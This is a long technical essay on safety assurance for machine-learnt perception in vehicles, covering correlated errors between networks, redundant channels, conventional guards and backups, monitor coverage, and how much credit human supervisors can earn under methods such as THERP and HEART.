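The errors of learnt systems overlap much more in the experiments so far. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured the correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.71 for networks trained on the same images and about 0.58 for networks trained on separate sets of images. Changing the structure of one network or its starting weights made almost no difference. Each network was wrong about 10% of the time, so at a correlation of 0.58, when one network erred, the other also erred roughly 62% of the time.

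Training networks to avoid each other's errors brought the correlation below 0.3, but only by lowering average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. With milder pressure, the correlation settled near 0.5 and the pair's combined accuracy rose by about one percentage point. In a group of five ordinary networks, each about 91% accurate, all five were wrong on 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six letters in a million.

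These were toy problems. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) studied a case closer to the site vehicle, running seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector, YOLOv8n, made errors on 19% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. Their figures for shared errors imply that YOLOv5n, an older detector from the same family, repeated at least 80% of YOLOv8n's errors, while FCOS, which is built differently, repeated at least 40%. When they used five different detectors, all five still failed on 4.4% of objects.

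A network's architecture is a poor guide to how much credit to give it as a second channel. Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures complement each other better, but in their results the pair with the most shared errors, SSD and YOLOv5n, combines two architectures, and SSD also belongs to the pair with the fewest. SSD had the lowest score of the five detectors they tested singly, and a weak detector will share more errors simply because it makes more.

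Another test ran one network on several cameras, spread over 1.2 metres at the front of the car. With five cameras, the network got about 9.7% of objects wrong in all five views at once. Running two different networks on one camera gave almost the same figure, 9.6%. Extra cameras of the same kind helped, but adding four reduced shared errors about as much as adding one different network.

Language models behave similarly, although researchers usually measure something else. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average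 correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong does not give their joint failure rate, because it leaves out how often both are wrong. Such agreement matters when models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. That correct answer is little use to a system that cannot tell which model gave it. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

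### Does the second channel have to be conventional?

The AMLAS note on redundancy covers only help from components that are not machine-learnt. The experiments support its caution about a second network that looks at the same image. If failures of the site vehicle's networks overlapped as much as those of the letter readers, the second network would fail in 62% of the cases where the first did. The detector could then be allowed to miss no more than about one person in 62,000, and the second network would reduce the testing by less than 40%.

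These results don't show that a conventional component would fail independently, though. Knight and Leveson's programs contained no machine learning and still failed together far more often than expected by chance. Their 2% is much lower than the 62% for networks, but the programs were also far more reliable and solved a different problem, so the gap can't be attributed to learning alone. None of these experiments paired a learnt detector with a conventional one, which would test the note directly.

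Whether channels have different inputs may matter more than whether they are learnt. Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.24. Networks given the same image had much higher correlations unless a great deal of accuracy was sacrificed. A learnt lidar detector could therefore be a better redundant channel for the camera network than a hand-written rule that searches the same camera image for human shapes.

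A stronger reason for the note's restriction is that engineers can usually produce the evidence needed for safety credit more easily for a simple conventional component, while a second network would need the same kind of difficult safety case as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby leave more room for learnt channels. Where even the guard needs ML to perceive its surroundings, they include diversity among the ways to reduce reliance on ML. That seems the better rule if developers can measure how much the channels' failures overlap. Where they cannot, the restriction in AMLAS is a reasonable default, provided nobody assumes that a component is independent just because it is not machine-learnt.

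### Separate sensors and Mobileye's argument

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to car makers, makes the best-known commercial case for separate channels. In its True Redundancy design, one channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds its own picture of the car's surroundings. Many other designs merge the sensors' data early, so no part of the system can do the job alone. Mobileye argues that its two channels will rarely fail together, so it can validate each to a much lower standard than a single combined system would need.

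The separation helps because darkness and glare affect a camera much more than a radar, and because engineers can test each channel by itself, which is impossible once a single network processes all the data. But the saving in validation depends on multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. Suppose each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000. Both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours if their failures are independent, but about once in a million hours if their failures have a correlation of 0.01.

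Gottschalk and colleagues derive this from an approximation for two channels that each fail with a small probability p and have a correlation of ρ:

P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρp.

Dividing the joint failure probability by p gives the probability that the second channel fails when the first does, which is about p + ρ. So if the correlation stays at 0.01, adding the second channel reduces the failure rate by at most a factor of 100, however reliable both channels become. In the paper's most favourable scenario for testing a self-driving car's perception, two independent channels reduce the number of labelled images needed from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01, the number is 37 billion. The paper notes that correlations this low are rare in nature, and the lowest measured without ruining accuracy were more than ten times higher.

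*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye researchers, requires only approximate independence between channels, meaning that the joint failure probability may exceed the product of the individual failure probabilities by some fixed factor. In the site vehicle's example that factor is 20. The argument is sound if the factor is known and small, but Mobileye is making a claim about its own product, and a buyer or regulator would need data on joint failures to check it. Camera, radar and lidar sit on the same car, so a parked van can hide a child from all of them, and heavy rain can weaken more than one at a time.

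Safety engineers have begun to include such effects in their analyses. In *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sari and Reuss (2019) propose extending the car industry's analysis of dependent failures to cover the performance limits of sensors and algorithms. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which Qiu and colleagues calculated the error rate of a multi-sensor system with and without correlation between the sensors, for four ways of combining them, and concluded that the correlation matters. These methods can account for the overlap between sensors, but someone still has to measure it.

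### Fewer misses, more false stops

So far the site vehicle has braked whenever either channel reported a person. This rule gives the fewest misses, because the vehicle drives on only if both channels miss the person. But a false report from either channel also stops the vehicle. If the detector causes a needless stop once in 50 hours and the radar once in 20, the vehicle makes up to seven needless stops in 100 hours.

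The opposite rule, which brakes only when both channels report a person, removes most false stops but is far more dangerous for a person in the path. Because a miss by either channel would prevent braking, the vehicle would fail to stop more often than with either channel alone. In the example with 100,000 encounters, it would fail to stop about 1,080 times instead of 20.

With three or more channels, a designer can choose a rule in between, such as a majority vote. But when only one channel reports an object, no rule can accept every correct report and reject every false one. Nagao and Machida treat an error as recoverable if at least one detector got that object right, whether the others missed a real person or reported one who wasn't there. A system would have to trust a lone report to recover the first kind of error and ignore one to recover the second, so the shared errors they measured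 understate the errors a real system would make.

Engineers also have to divide the limit on false stops differently from the limit on misses. Suppose the site allows one needless hard stop in 100 hours. A detector working alone could use the whole allowance, but it has to share it with a radar that can also trigger the brakes. An equal split leaves the detector one false stop in 200 hours. Adding the radar has made the detector's limit on misses five times more lenient and its limit on false stops twice as strict.

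The detector has to miss no more than one person in 20,000 encounters and cause no more than one false stop in 200 hours, both at the same confidence threshold. The developers cannot demonstrate the miss rate at a low threshold and the false-stop rate at a high one.

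## Conventional guards and backups around an ML component

A guard checks the ML component's output, unlike the site vehicle's radar in the earlier examples, which looked for people without checking what the detector had reported. When the guard finds a problem, it may hand the task to an alternative function, called a backup. If the guard and the backup are simple conventional equipment, engineers can assure them by established methods. How much this reduces what the ML component must guarantee depends on how the parts are arranged, what share of dangerous failures the guard catches, and whether the guard can recognise danger without ML.

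### From a single channel to run-time assurance

Fenn and colleagues review the standard arrangements in aviation and ask what changes when the main function contains ML.

| Arrangement | Protects against | What the ML component must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Nothing | Meet the whole requirement |
| Monitor that cuts off bad outputs | Wrong outputs | Keep working often enough, since nothing replaces it |
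| Backup that takes over | Loss of the function | Recognise its own failures and hand over |
| Monitor and backup combined | Wrong outputs and loss of the function | Fail only in ways the monitor can recognise |
| Run-time assurance | The same, with checks on both inputs and outputs | Fail only in ways the monitors can recognise |

An example of a single channel is a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, so any failure of the network is a failure of the vehicle. Fenn and colleagues think this design may be acceptable where the safety requirements are minimal, but probably not where they are stricter.

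A monitor alone may be enough for the site vehicle, which can stop if the monitor rejects a steering command as too sharp for the current speed, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

A backup takes over when the ML component fails, but in the basic pattern the component has to detect its own failure and trigger the backup. That is easy when equipment loses power, because its output stops. But a detector that misses a person gives the same output as it would for an empty road. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that perception software can diagnose such errors.

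Engineers therefore usually combine the two, with a separate monitor that decides when to switch to the backup. If the monitor observes the ML component's inputs, its designers must know which inputs the component handles badly. If it observes the outputs, they need a definition of a safe output that holds for any input. They can also give the monitor its own sensor for difficult conditions, such as a light meter that takes a camera network out of service at dusk. A light meter is easy to assure, but it detects only one cause of failure, which the designers must have anticipated.

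Run-time assurance, or the simplex pattern, is the most general form. Conventional monitors check inputs and outputs, and a switch transfers control to an assured alternative when a check fails. Fenn and colleagues cite compelling evidence that the pattern works in aircraft, but they expect difficulties when the monitored function is learnt, partly because many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are also learnt.

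Switching to the backup can also be dangerous, for example if it takes over halfway through a turn and steers differently. How often it takes over matters too. If dust disables the site vehicle's camera network for half the day, the vehicle spends that time under the control of a backup that can only drive forward at walking pace.

Some guards correct an output instead of blocking it. In one design, the guard replaces an estimate of tyre grip with a worst-case value whenever the ML component outputs a high uncertainty. Fenn and colleagues point out that a model can output a wrong estimate with low uncertainty, in which case the guard does not replace it.

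### What a guard catches and what it costs

Coverage is the share of the ML component's dangerous failures that the guard detects and handles in time to prevent harm. If the component fails dangerously r times an hour and the guard's coverage is c, then r × (1 − c) failures an hour get through, where 1 − c is the guard's conditional failure probability.

A failure counts as covered only if every step after it succeeds. Suppose the site vehicle's guard detects 99.5% of the detector's dangerous failures, reacts early enough in 99% of those cases, and triggers a backup that stops the vehicle in 99% of the cases where the guard reacts in time. Coverage is then about 97.5%, so the detector may fail dangerously at most once in about 2,500 encounters, compared with once in 1,000 if coverage were 99%.

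A guard can also do harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. The remaining risk therefore has two parts:

risk per hour = S₁ × r × (1 − c) + S₂ × f,

where f is the number of needless interventions per hour, S₁ is the average harm from a failure that gets through, and S₂ is the average harm from a needless intervention.

Suppose the site vehicle meets ten people an hour and its detector misses one in 1,000, or one every 100 hours. With 99% coverage, the guard lets through one miss every 10,000 hours. It also brakes needlessly once every 50 hours, and one in 200 of those stops ends with a truck hitting the vehicle from behind, which adds one collision every 10,000 hours. If the two kinds of accident are equally severe, the guard causes as much harm as it fails to prevent. It is still well worth having, because it cuts the total from 100 harmful events every 10,000 hours to two.

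Suppose the engineers make the guard more sensitive, which raises coverage to 99.9% but makes the vehicle brake needlessly every ten hours. Misses fall to one per 100,000 hours, but rear-end collisions rise to 50 per 100,000 hours, so the total risk is about two and a half times what it was before. Under a requirement that specifies only coverage, this change would count as an improvement.

Designers can also restrict alarms too much. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel. The one in charge was computing the correct pump commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but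 the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. An alarm based on distribution would have come much earlier in the flight and would seldom be false, so a better choice of alarm condition can reduce the risk from both missed and false alarms.

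A single coverage figure can also hide a group of people whom the guard protects badly. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, which describes how the chip maker evaluates driving software, Topan, Anand and colleagues cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. In his example, a car is safer than human drivers overall, but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests, which nearly everyone on a building site wears.

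### A guard that may have no faults at all

Measuring coverage directly is as slow as measuring how often a second channel fails when the first has failed, because engineers have to wait for the ML component's rare failures. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid this wait when the guard is simple enough to contain no faults. The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant, whose secondary protection system was so simple that one could plausibly claim its design had no faults.

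They call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Since assessors can't be certain of that, they assign a probability that the channel is imperfect. If p is the probability that the ML component fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q is the probability that the guard is imperfect, then

P(system fails) ≤ p × q.

The system fails only if the ML component and the guard both fail. A perfect guard never fails, so every system failure requires both a failure of the ML component and an imperfect guard. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect guard fails whenever the ML component does. Whether the guard is perfect depends on its design and doesn't change from one encounter to the next. A failure of the ML component in one encounter is therefore no evidence about whether the guard is perfect,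 and the probability of system failure is at most the probability that the ML component fails multiplied by the probability that the guard is imperfect. If both channels are known only to fail rarely, their failure probabilities cannot safely be multiplied, because the same encounters may be hard for both.

The argument does not depend on how the first channel works, so that channel can be a neural network, provided that representative tests support the value of p. Littlewood and Rushby consider such tests feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. They suggest values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, though they admit that nobody has much experience assessing such probabilities.

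If the site vehicle's detector fails once in 1,000 encounters and its guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000, exactly the vehicle's limit. This is an average over the guards that the developers might have produced. There is a 99% chance that the guard is perfect and the vehicle never misses a stop. If the guard is imperfect, the vehicle could in the worst case fail once in 1,000 encounters, a hundred times its limit. Every other vehicle with the same guard would fail as often, so a regulator might reasonably want more than a good average before approving a large fleet.

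The bound also leaves out causes that defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these and conservatively assume that the system then always fails:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, the same limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With that value, the site vehicle's bound rises to about two in 100,000, twice what it is allowed. The engineers would have to justify a smaller C, because C alone equals the allowed bound and a better detector would not reduce it. If they could defend one in 200,000, the detector would need to fail no more than once in 2,000 encounters.

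In their formula, C must also account for any link between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels. An assessor who sees the detector fail might doubt that the developers understood the task, and so doubt the guard as well. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses the same two-channel problem with a method that Littlewood and Rushby summarize as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that q is too. The assessor can then be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands, whether or not the two beliefs are linked. This gives a level of confidence in an upper limit on the probability of failure, but no overall probability of failure.

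The result uses a demanding meaning of "perfect". A claim of perfection must cover the design of the whole channel, including its sensors. Proving that a program matches its specification is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. Engineers must account for random hardware failures separately. The ML component must not be able to disable the guard except through causes already included in C. A single failure of the guard in acceptance testing refutes the claim, and the developers must then replace the channel.

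A learnt pedestrian detector cannot meet this standard as a guard. Every such detector misses some people, so its probability of being imperfect is 1 and the bound becomes p, the same as with no guard at all. It may still catch many failures, but to claim credit for them, engineers have to return to measuring how far the two channels' failures overlap. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but this doesn't help with a detector that regularly misses people. A small network with a precisely specified task might be an exception. Fenn and colleagues think engineers could formally verify a learnt implementation of switching logic if they could state exactly what it should do. A pedestrian detector doesn't meet that condition, because nobody can state exactly which arrangements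 of pixels show a person.

For a guard that watches a continuously running function, Littlewood and Rushby replace p with the function's failure rate. If the guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, it reduces the rate of undetected dangerous failures almost a thousandfold, except for those that arise in shared parts. Needless interventions are harder to control because the guard alone, or a part it shares with the main function, causes them. If a needless intervention is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby would want the chance that the guard is imperfect in this respect to be about one in a million. They would accept about one in 1,000 if tests showed that even an imperfect guard would seldom intervene needlessly.

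A guard can also meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second, treated them as a sign of a faulty data link, and reset the link. Its designers had considered such rates physically implausible, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast.

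Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitored condition matches the real danger is a matter of reliability, because the match is better in some situations than in others. That greatly limits how useful their result is for the site vehicle. Even if engineers verify perfectly that the guard brakes whenever the radar reports an echo in the vehicle's path, the vehicle still drives on if a person behind a stack of pipes returns no clear echo. The 1% chance of imperfection covers mistakes in the braking rule but not the radar's misses, which vary from one encounter to the next and may well coincide with the detector's.

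### What a guard can perceive

A guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a block of airspace can allow for navigation errors by acting early. If the position estimate may be wrong by 10 metres and the aircraft needs 200 metres to turn back, the guard can act 210 metres before the boundary. Similar guards can keep many robots inside a virtual boundary.

A guard that protects pedestrians needs a fuller picture of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby divide such a picture into a local model, which records what is currently around the vehicle, and a domain model, which describes how things move and interact. A guard can check a planned action using conventional software and a human-written domain model, such as the physics of braking. But if ML perception built the local model and missed a pedestrian, the guard checks the action as if the pedestrian were not there, and the action passes.

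Bloomfield and Rushby observe that several well-known safety functions for self-driving cars have this weakness if they use the main system's local model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules from Mobileye, can rule out a manoeuvre that would bring the car too close to another road user. REDriver compares planned paths with Chinese traffic laws. These functions still protect against bad decisions about people the model includes, so engineers can claim credit for them against planning errors.

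The same limit applies to a guard that corrects the detector's boxes. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method that enlarges each box just enough to contain the whole object, based on how closely boxes matched objects during development. This could help the site vehicle when the detector draws a box around only half of a person, but not when it draws no box at all.

Giving the guard its own perception avoids the shared omission. The guard's task can be simpler than the main system's, which has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian and estimate where each will go. The guard could treat everything as the same kind of obstacle, with a generous margin around it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible, but hard to demonstrate, that such a simple model would be more trustworthy. Two models of the same scene also disagree, which causes false alarms. Fenn and colleagues report an opposing argument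 from work on "model-centred assurance", that the main system will always have better perception than its monitors, so the monitors should build their model from the same inputs. Sharing inputs makes the guard better in typical conditions but gives up much of the protection against a blinded sensor.

### Learnt layers above a crude backup

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. They call a design assured if engineers can justify a guarantee about its safety, not just observe that it usually behaves well.

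| Design | Basis for the guard's checks | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| ML perception and driving without a guard | None | No |
| Conventional backup guard | Its own sensing, without ML | Yes |
| Conventional check on planned actions | The main system's local model | No |
| Action check and backup guard | The main model; separate sensing for the backup | Yes, through the backup |
| Action check with its own ML perception | A second, separate model | No |
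| Action check on a model that diverse ML systems build together | One shared model | Weakly |
| The same diverse model and action check, with a backup guard | The shared model; separate sensing for the backup | Yes, through the backup |
| The same, with several specialised backup guards and an assured selector | The shared model; separate sensing suited to each situation | Yes, through the backups |

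Every design described as assured has a backup guard that perceives without ML. The other layers can improve the vehicle's behaviour but don't provide the guarantee.

Their preference for one shared model over two separate ones is debatable. They reason that neither of two separate models has any assurance unless the models are compared in some way, while several diverse systems contributing to one model give it a little. But the action check cannot react to a pedestrian dropped by the software that combines the systems' results, and the Uber crash in Arizona showed how badly such software can work. A second model might still include the pedestrian.

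Bloomfield and Rushby would reduce this danger by building the shared model through prediction. The software predicts what the sensors should register next and investigates large errors. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes from the images, the software looks for an explanation rather than just deleting the car from the model. For example, it may infer that a white truck, undetected against clouds, is hiding the car. It then adds the truck to the model and prompts a cautious response such as changing lanes. They claim only modest confidence for this approach.

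A conventional backup guard is crude. It may brake hard for a cardboard box, and on a busy street it might do so too often to be acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a solution from nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back if it drifts towards an unsafe state, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system is there to avoid shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

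In a car, a learnt safety layer would act as the limitation system. The main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The safety layer would detect an unknown obstacle and change lanes early as a precaution, so the backup would not need to brake hard.

The site vehicle suits this arrangement. Its backup could be a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for anything over 30 centimetres high within six metres, which leaves a metre to spare at 5 metres per second if the brakes respond at once. The scanner doesn't need to distinguish a person from a pallet. But if the vehicle's route takes it towards 200 pallets, barriers and heaps of sand a day, the scanner alone would stop it 200 times, compared with once if the learnt layers steer round all but one of them.

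The learnt layers then have a testable requirement. They may fail to keep clear of an obstacle at most once in 200 approaches, and it takes about 600 trials without a failure to support this at 95% confidence. They get no credit in the argument for the hazard of hitting a person, so the scanner has to meet that limit by itself. It will miss someone lying flat on the ground, and it cannot prevent a collision with someone who steps out two metres ahead. Engineers would have to deal with those cases separately, perhaps by lowering the speed near stacked material.

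This becomes much harder on public roads. A car at 30 mph needs about 30 metres to stop comfortably, and a rule that stopped it for any object within 30 metres would also stop it for vans parked on bends. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several backup guards, each suited to one situation. Radar with emergency braking might work in dense traffic, while on a motorway cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car. An assured detector would select the right guard. They think this task looks simple enough to perform without ML, or with ML that engineers have good reason to trust. The detector's mistakes would be serious, though, because the wrong guard might miss the hazard.

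Emergency braking also addresses only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification that sorts 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also give the contrary view that the exact circumstances hardly matter in the last second, since the car can only brake or swerve. That view is persuasive for choosing a response, but the system must still detect the danger in each category. The main system also has to be designed around the backup. It may have to reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would trigger the brakes.

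Calling a design with a backup "assured" can therefore suggest more than engineers have shown. The label is justified when the backup can detect the hazard without ML, as the laser scanner mostly can at low speed. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that, for a car on a city street, engineers need to justify carefully both the backup's coverage and the acceptability of its interventions.

### NVIDIA's parallel safety stack

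A broadly similar design is entering production cars. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its DRIVE AV software would reach American roads by the end of the year in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end AI system does the main driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. In a separate announcement, NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA describes a similar combination in a new Mercedes S-Class as ready for level 4, at which a car drives itself within set conditions without needing a human to take over.

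If the classical stack perceives people with its own sensors and without ML, it could be the assured backup that Bloomfield and Rushby want. If it uses ML for perception, it is at best a weakly assured layer, even if its braking rules are conventional. NVIDIA's descriptions do not make clear which is the case. In June 2026 NVIDIA described the safety functions as deterministic and rule-based, but listed "world model perception" among them without explaining how it works. Being deterministic does not rule out ML, because a trained network can also give the same output whenever it receives the same input. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but this does not establish that the checks have separate perception.

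The January and June announcements give no coverage figure, so an outsider cannot calculate how much the classical stack reduces the requirement on the AI. Topan and colleagues publish some targets, which they call illustrative. A driver-assistance system should brake for a phantom obstacle at high speed no more than once in 10,000 hours. The same limit applies to a level 4 car's camera errors about obstacles that matter for a lane change. The whole vehicle should cause a death no more than once in 10 million to 100 million hours.

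The last two targets differ by a factor of at least 1,000. Part of this gap exists because most perception errors don't kill anyone, since the lane may be clear or another driver may brake. Redundant components in the car may account for another part. To allocate the camera's requirement, an engineer would need to know how much of the gap each explains and what evidence supports that figure, but the illustrative targets don't include this breakdown.

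The testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety management plans and the verification and validation strategy for NVIDIA's level 4 system against the car industry's standards for functional safety, performance limits and AI. The assessment covered plans, so it doesn't measure how often the classical stack catches the AI's errors. According to NVIDIA, the core of its operating system complies with ASIL D, but that rating doesn't cover how well the car detects pedestrians.

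NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that inspects how partners integrate its products. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory, but the laboratory still belongs to the company whose products it inspects.

The most direct outside evidence about performance is the CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe and tests their active safety functions. Those functions contributed to the rating, so Euro NCAP has shown that the car can avoid or soften some collisions in set scenarios. To estimate coverage, a tester would have to examine cases where the AI system made a dangerous error and check whether the classical stack corrected it in time.

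The CLA system is level 2 driver assistance, so the car can steer and brake but the driver must supervise it throughout. If both stacks miss a pedestrian, only the driver can stop the car.

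## Human oversight and human fallback as safety measures

A driver who supervises an assisted car has to see a pedestrian, realise that the car isn't going to brake, and brake in time. Engineers who rely on the driver need evidence that the driver can do each of these things, just as they would need evidence that a radar works. How reliable they can claim the driver is depends on the driver's task, especially on how much time and information it allows.

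### Four jobs a person can have

A person may check every output before anyone acts on it, supervise the system continuously, take over when the system prompts them to, or assist a vehicle remotely.

| Role | Must notice | Must know | Must decide and do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every output | An error that may look plausible | The right answer, or how to find it from independent information | Accept, correct or reject the output | Minutes or more, if the workload allows |
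| Supervising continuously | That something is going wrong, often without an alarm | How the system normally behaves and where it tends to fail | Whether to intervene, then brake or steer | Often a few seconds or less |
| Taking over on request | The request, then the situation behind it | What is nearby and what the system has stopped doing | How to continue safely, then take control | About ten seconds in a car, longer in a control room |
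| Assisting remotely | What the vehicle needs and what its cameras show | Local traffic rules and the limits of the view | Answer a question or suggest a path | Seconds to minutes, while the vehicle keeps itself safe |

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses three broader levels: the AI acts only when someone asks it to, a person approves its key decisions, or a person supervises and steps in when necessary. These levels describe who has authority over the system, but not how long that person has to act.

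Adelard also separates the steps in handling an error: suspecting a problem, establishing that there is an error, looking for the cause, stopping further harm and correcting the error. A clinician who doubts a model's reading of an X-ray can work through these steps and ask a colleague. The site vehicle's supervisor has to brake on suspicion alone, which means accepting some needless stops. For systems that make decisions in real time, Adelard warns that oversight may amount to little more than reviewing logs and periodic audits. If an accident reveals a fault, an audit may stop the fault from recurring but comes too late to prevent that accident.

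Even a person with good instruments may misread the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the crash of a Boeing 737-400 at Kegworth, England, in January 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier 737s, in which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they blamed that engine for the smoke and shut it down. Several instruments correctly showed a fault on the left, but the pilots did not change their minds, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby expect similar trouble when people oversee AI, because the person and the AI system build different models of the world from different information.

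### Skill without time, and time without information

If someone steps into the site vehicle's path 10 metres ahead while it is travelling at 5 metres per second, the vehicle must start braking within one second. Even a skilled supervisor who takes two seconds to react will press the brake only as the vehicle reaches the person. The supervisor's conditional failure probability in encounters like this one is close to 100%.

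Other encounters leave more time. If 70% of the detector's misses leave the supervisor more than two seconds to react, and the supervisor prevents a collision in 90% of those cases, the supervisor catches 63% of all misses. The detector could then miss people about 2.7 times as often as it could without a supervisor. Better training could raise the 90%, but raising the 70% would require a slower vehicle or a longer line of sight.

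Suppose a reviewer has plenty of time to check inspection photographs for cracks but sees only those a model selects. Of 10,000 photographs, 100 show cracks, and the model selects 300, including 95 of the cracked ones. A perfect reviewer would reject all 205 false alarms, but the other five cracked parts would stay in service because nobody looks at their photographs. The review therefore justifies a much looser limit on the model's false alarms but no change to its limit on missed cracks. If the reviewer also examines a random tenth of the unselected photographs, the model can be allowed to miss about 11% more cracks.

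Human oversight can mean a supervisor who has all the necessary information but too little time to act on it, or a reviewer who has plenty of time but never sees the failures that matter. Either may be excellent at the job. For each type of failure, an engineer therefore has to ask whether the person will see it in time to act before considering how well the person performs.

### Human error as a probability

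For decades, safety engineers have estimated how often people fail at a task. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. An analyst divides a task into steps, such as reading a gauge and closing a valve, and looks up a basic error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, accounts for the chance that someone notices and corrects the error, and combines the results in a tree of possible outcomes.

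THERP includes a correction that bears directly on safety credit. When one person fails at a task, another who checks it becomes more likely to fail too, perhaps because both trust the same gauge. If N is the second person's normal error probability, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence:

| Dependence | Probability that the second person also fails | If N is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
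| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | About 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Even at low dependence, a second person who normally never makes mistakes still fails 5% of the time when the first has failed. An analyst can therefore credit the second person with reducing the probability of failure by at most a factor of 20 at low dependence, seven at moderate and two at high. Swain and Guttmann wrote these rules for people in nuclear plants, and the rules do not establish which level fits a person who checks a neural network. But under their method, an analyst cannot simply assume that a checker's ordinary error rate still applies when the first safeguard has failed.

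HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a quicker method that Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. The analyst picks the closest of a few generic tasks and then multiplies its error probability by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

factor = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1.

The proportion, between 0 and 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies. For the site supervisor, the closest task might be a fairly simple one done quickly or with little attention, for which HEART gives an error probability of 9%. A shortage of time can multiply that probability by up to 11. If the analyst sets the proportion at 0.4, the multiplier is 5 and the supervisor fails 45% of the time. The failure rate is 18% at a proportion of 0.1 and 81% at 0.8. Changing this one judgement from 0.1 to 0.8 reduces the credit for the same supervisor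 from a factor of 5.6 to 1.2.

Data from real operations would narrow this range. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) points out that such data may be scarce for tasks involving ML, and that too much or too little trust in the new system can change how people fail. An engineer can still use THERP or HEART to compare two designs, or to show that a claimed 1% failure rate is implausible for a rushed task, but these methods give weak support for an exact figure in a safety argument.

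### How much credit the rules allow

Because human performance is uncertain, several industries set advance limits on how much risk reduction engineers may claim for it. In process plants, analysts usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. This credit normally requires an alarm that still works after the original failure, a written and practised response, and enough time to complete it, often at least ten minutes in a control room. If the control system that failed also displays the alarm, the operator may never see it. The site supervisor, who has a few seconds and no alarm, meets none of the usual conditions for this credit.

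British nuclear regulation is stricter about time. According to ONR's 2021 report, its safety principles rule out any need for human intervention in fast-acting faults, taken as those that develop within 30 minutes. Designers have to provide automatic protection for that period. Operators may still act sooner, and usually will, but the safety argument cannot depend on them. The 30 minutes allow for diagnosis as well as action, since operators may face dozens of alarms and have to work out what has happened before acting.

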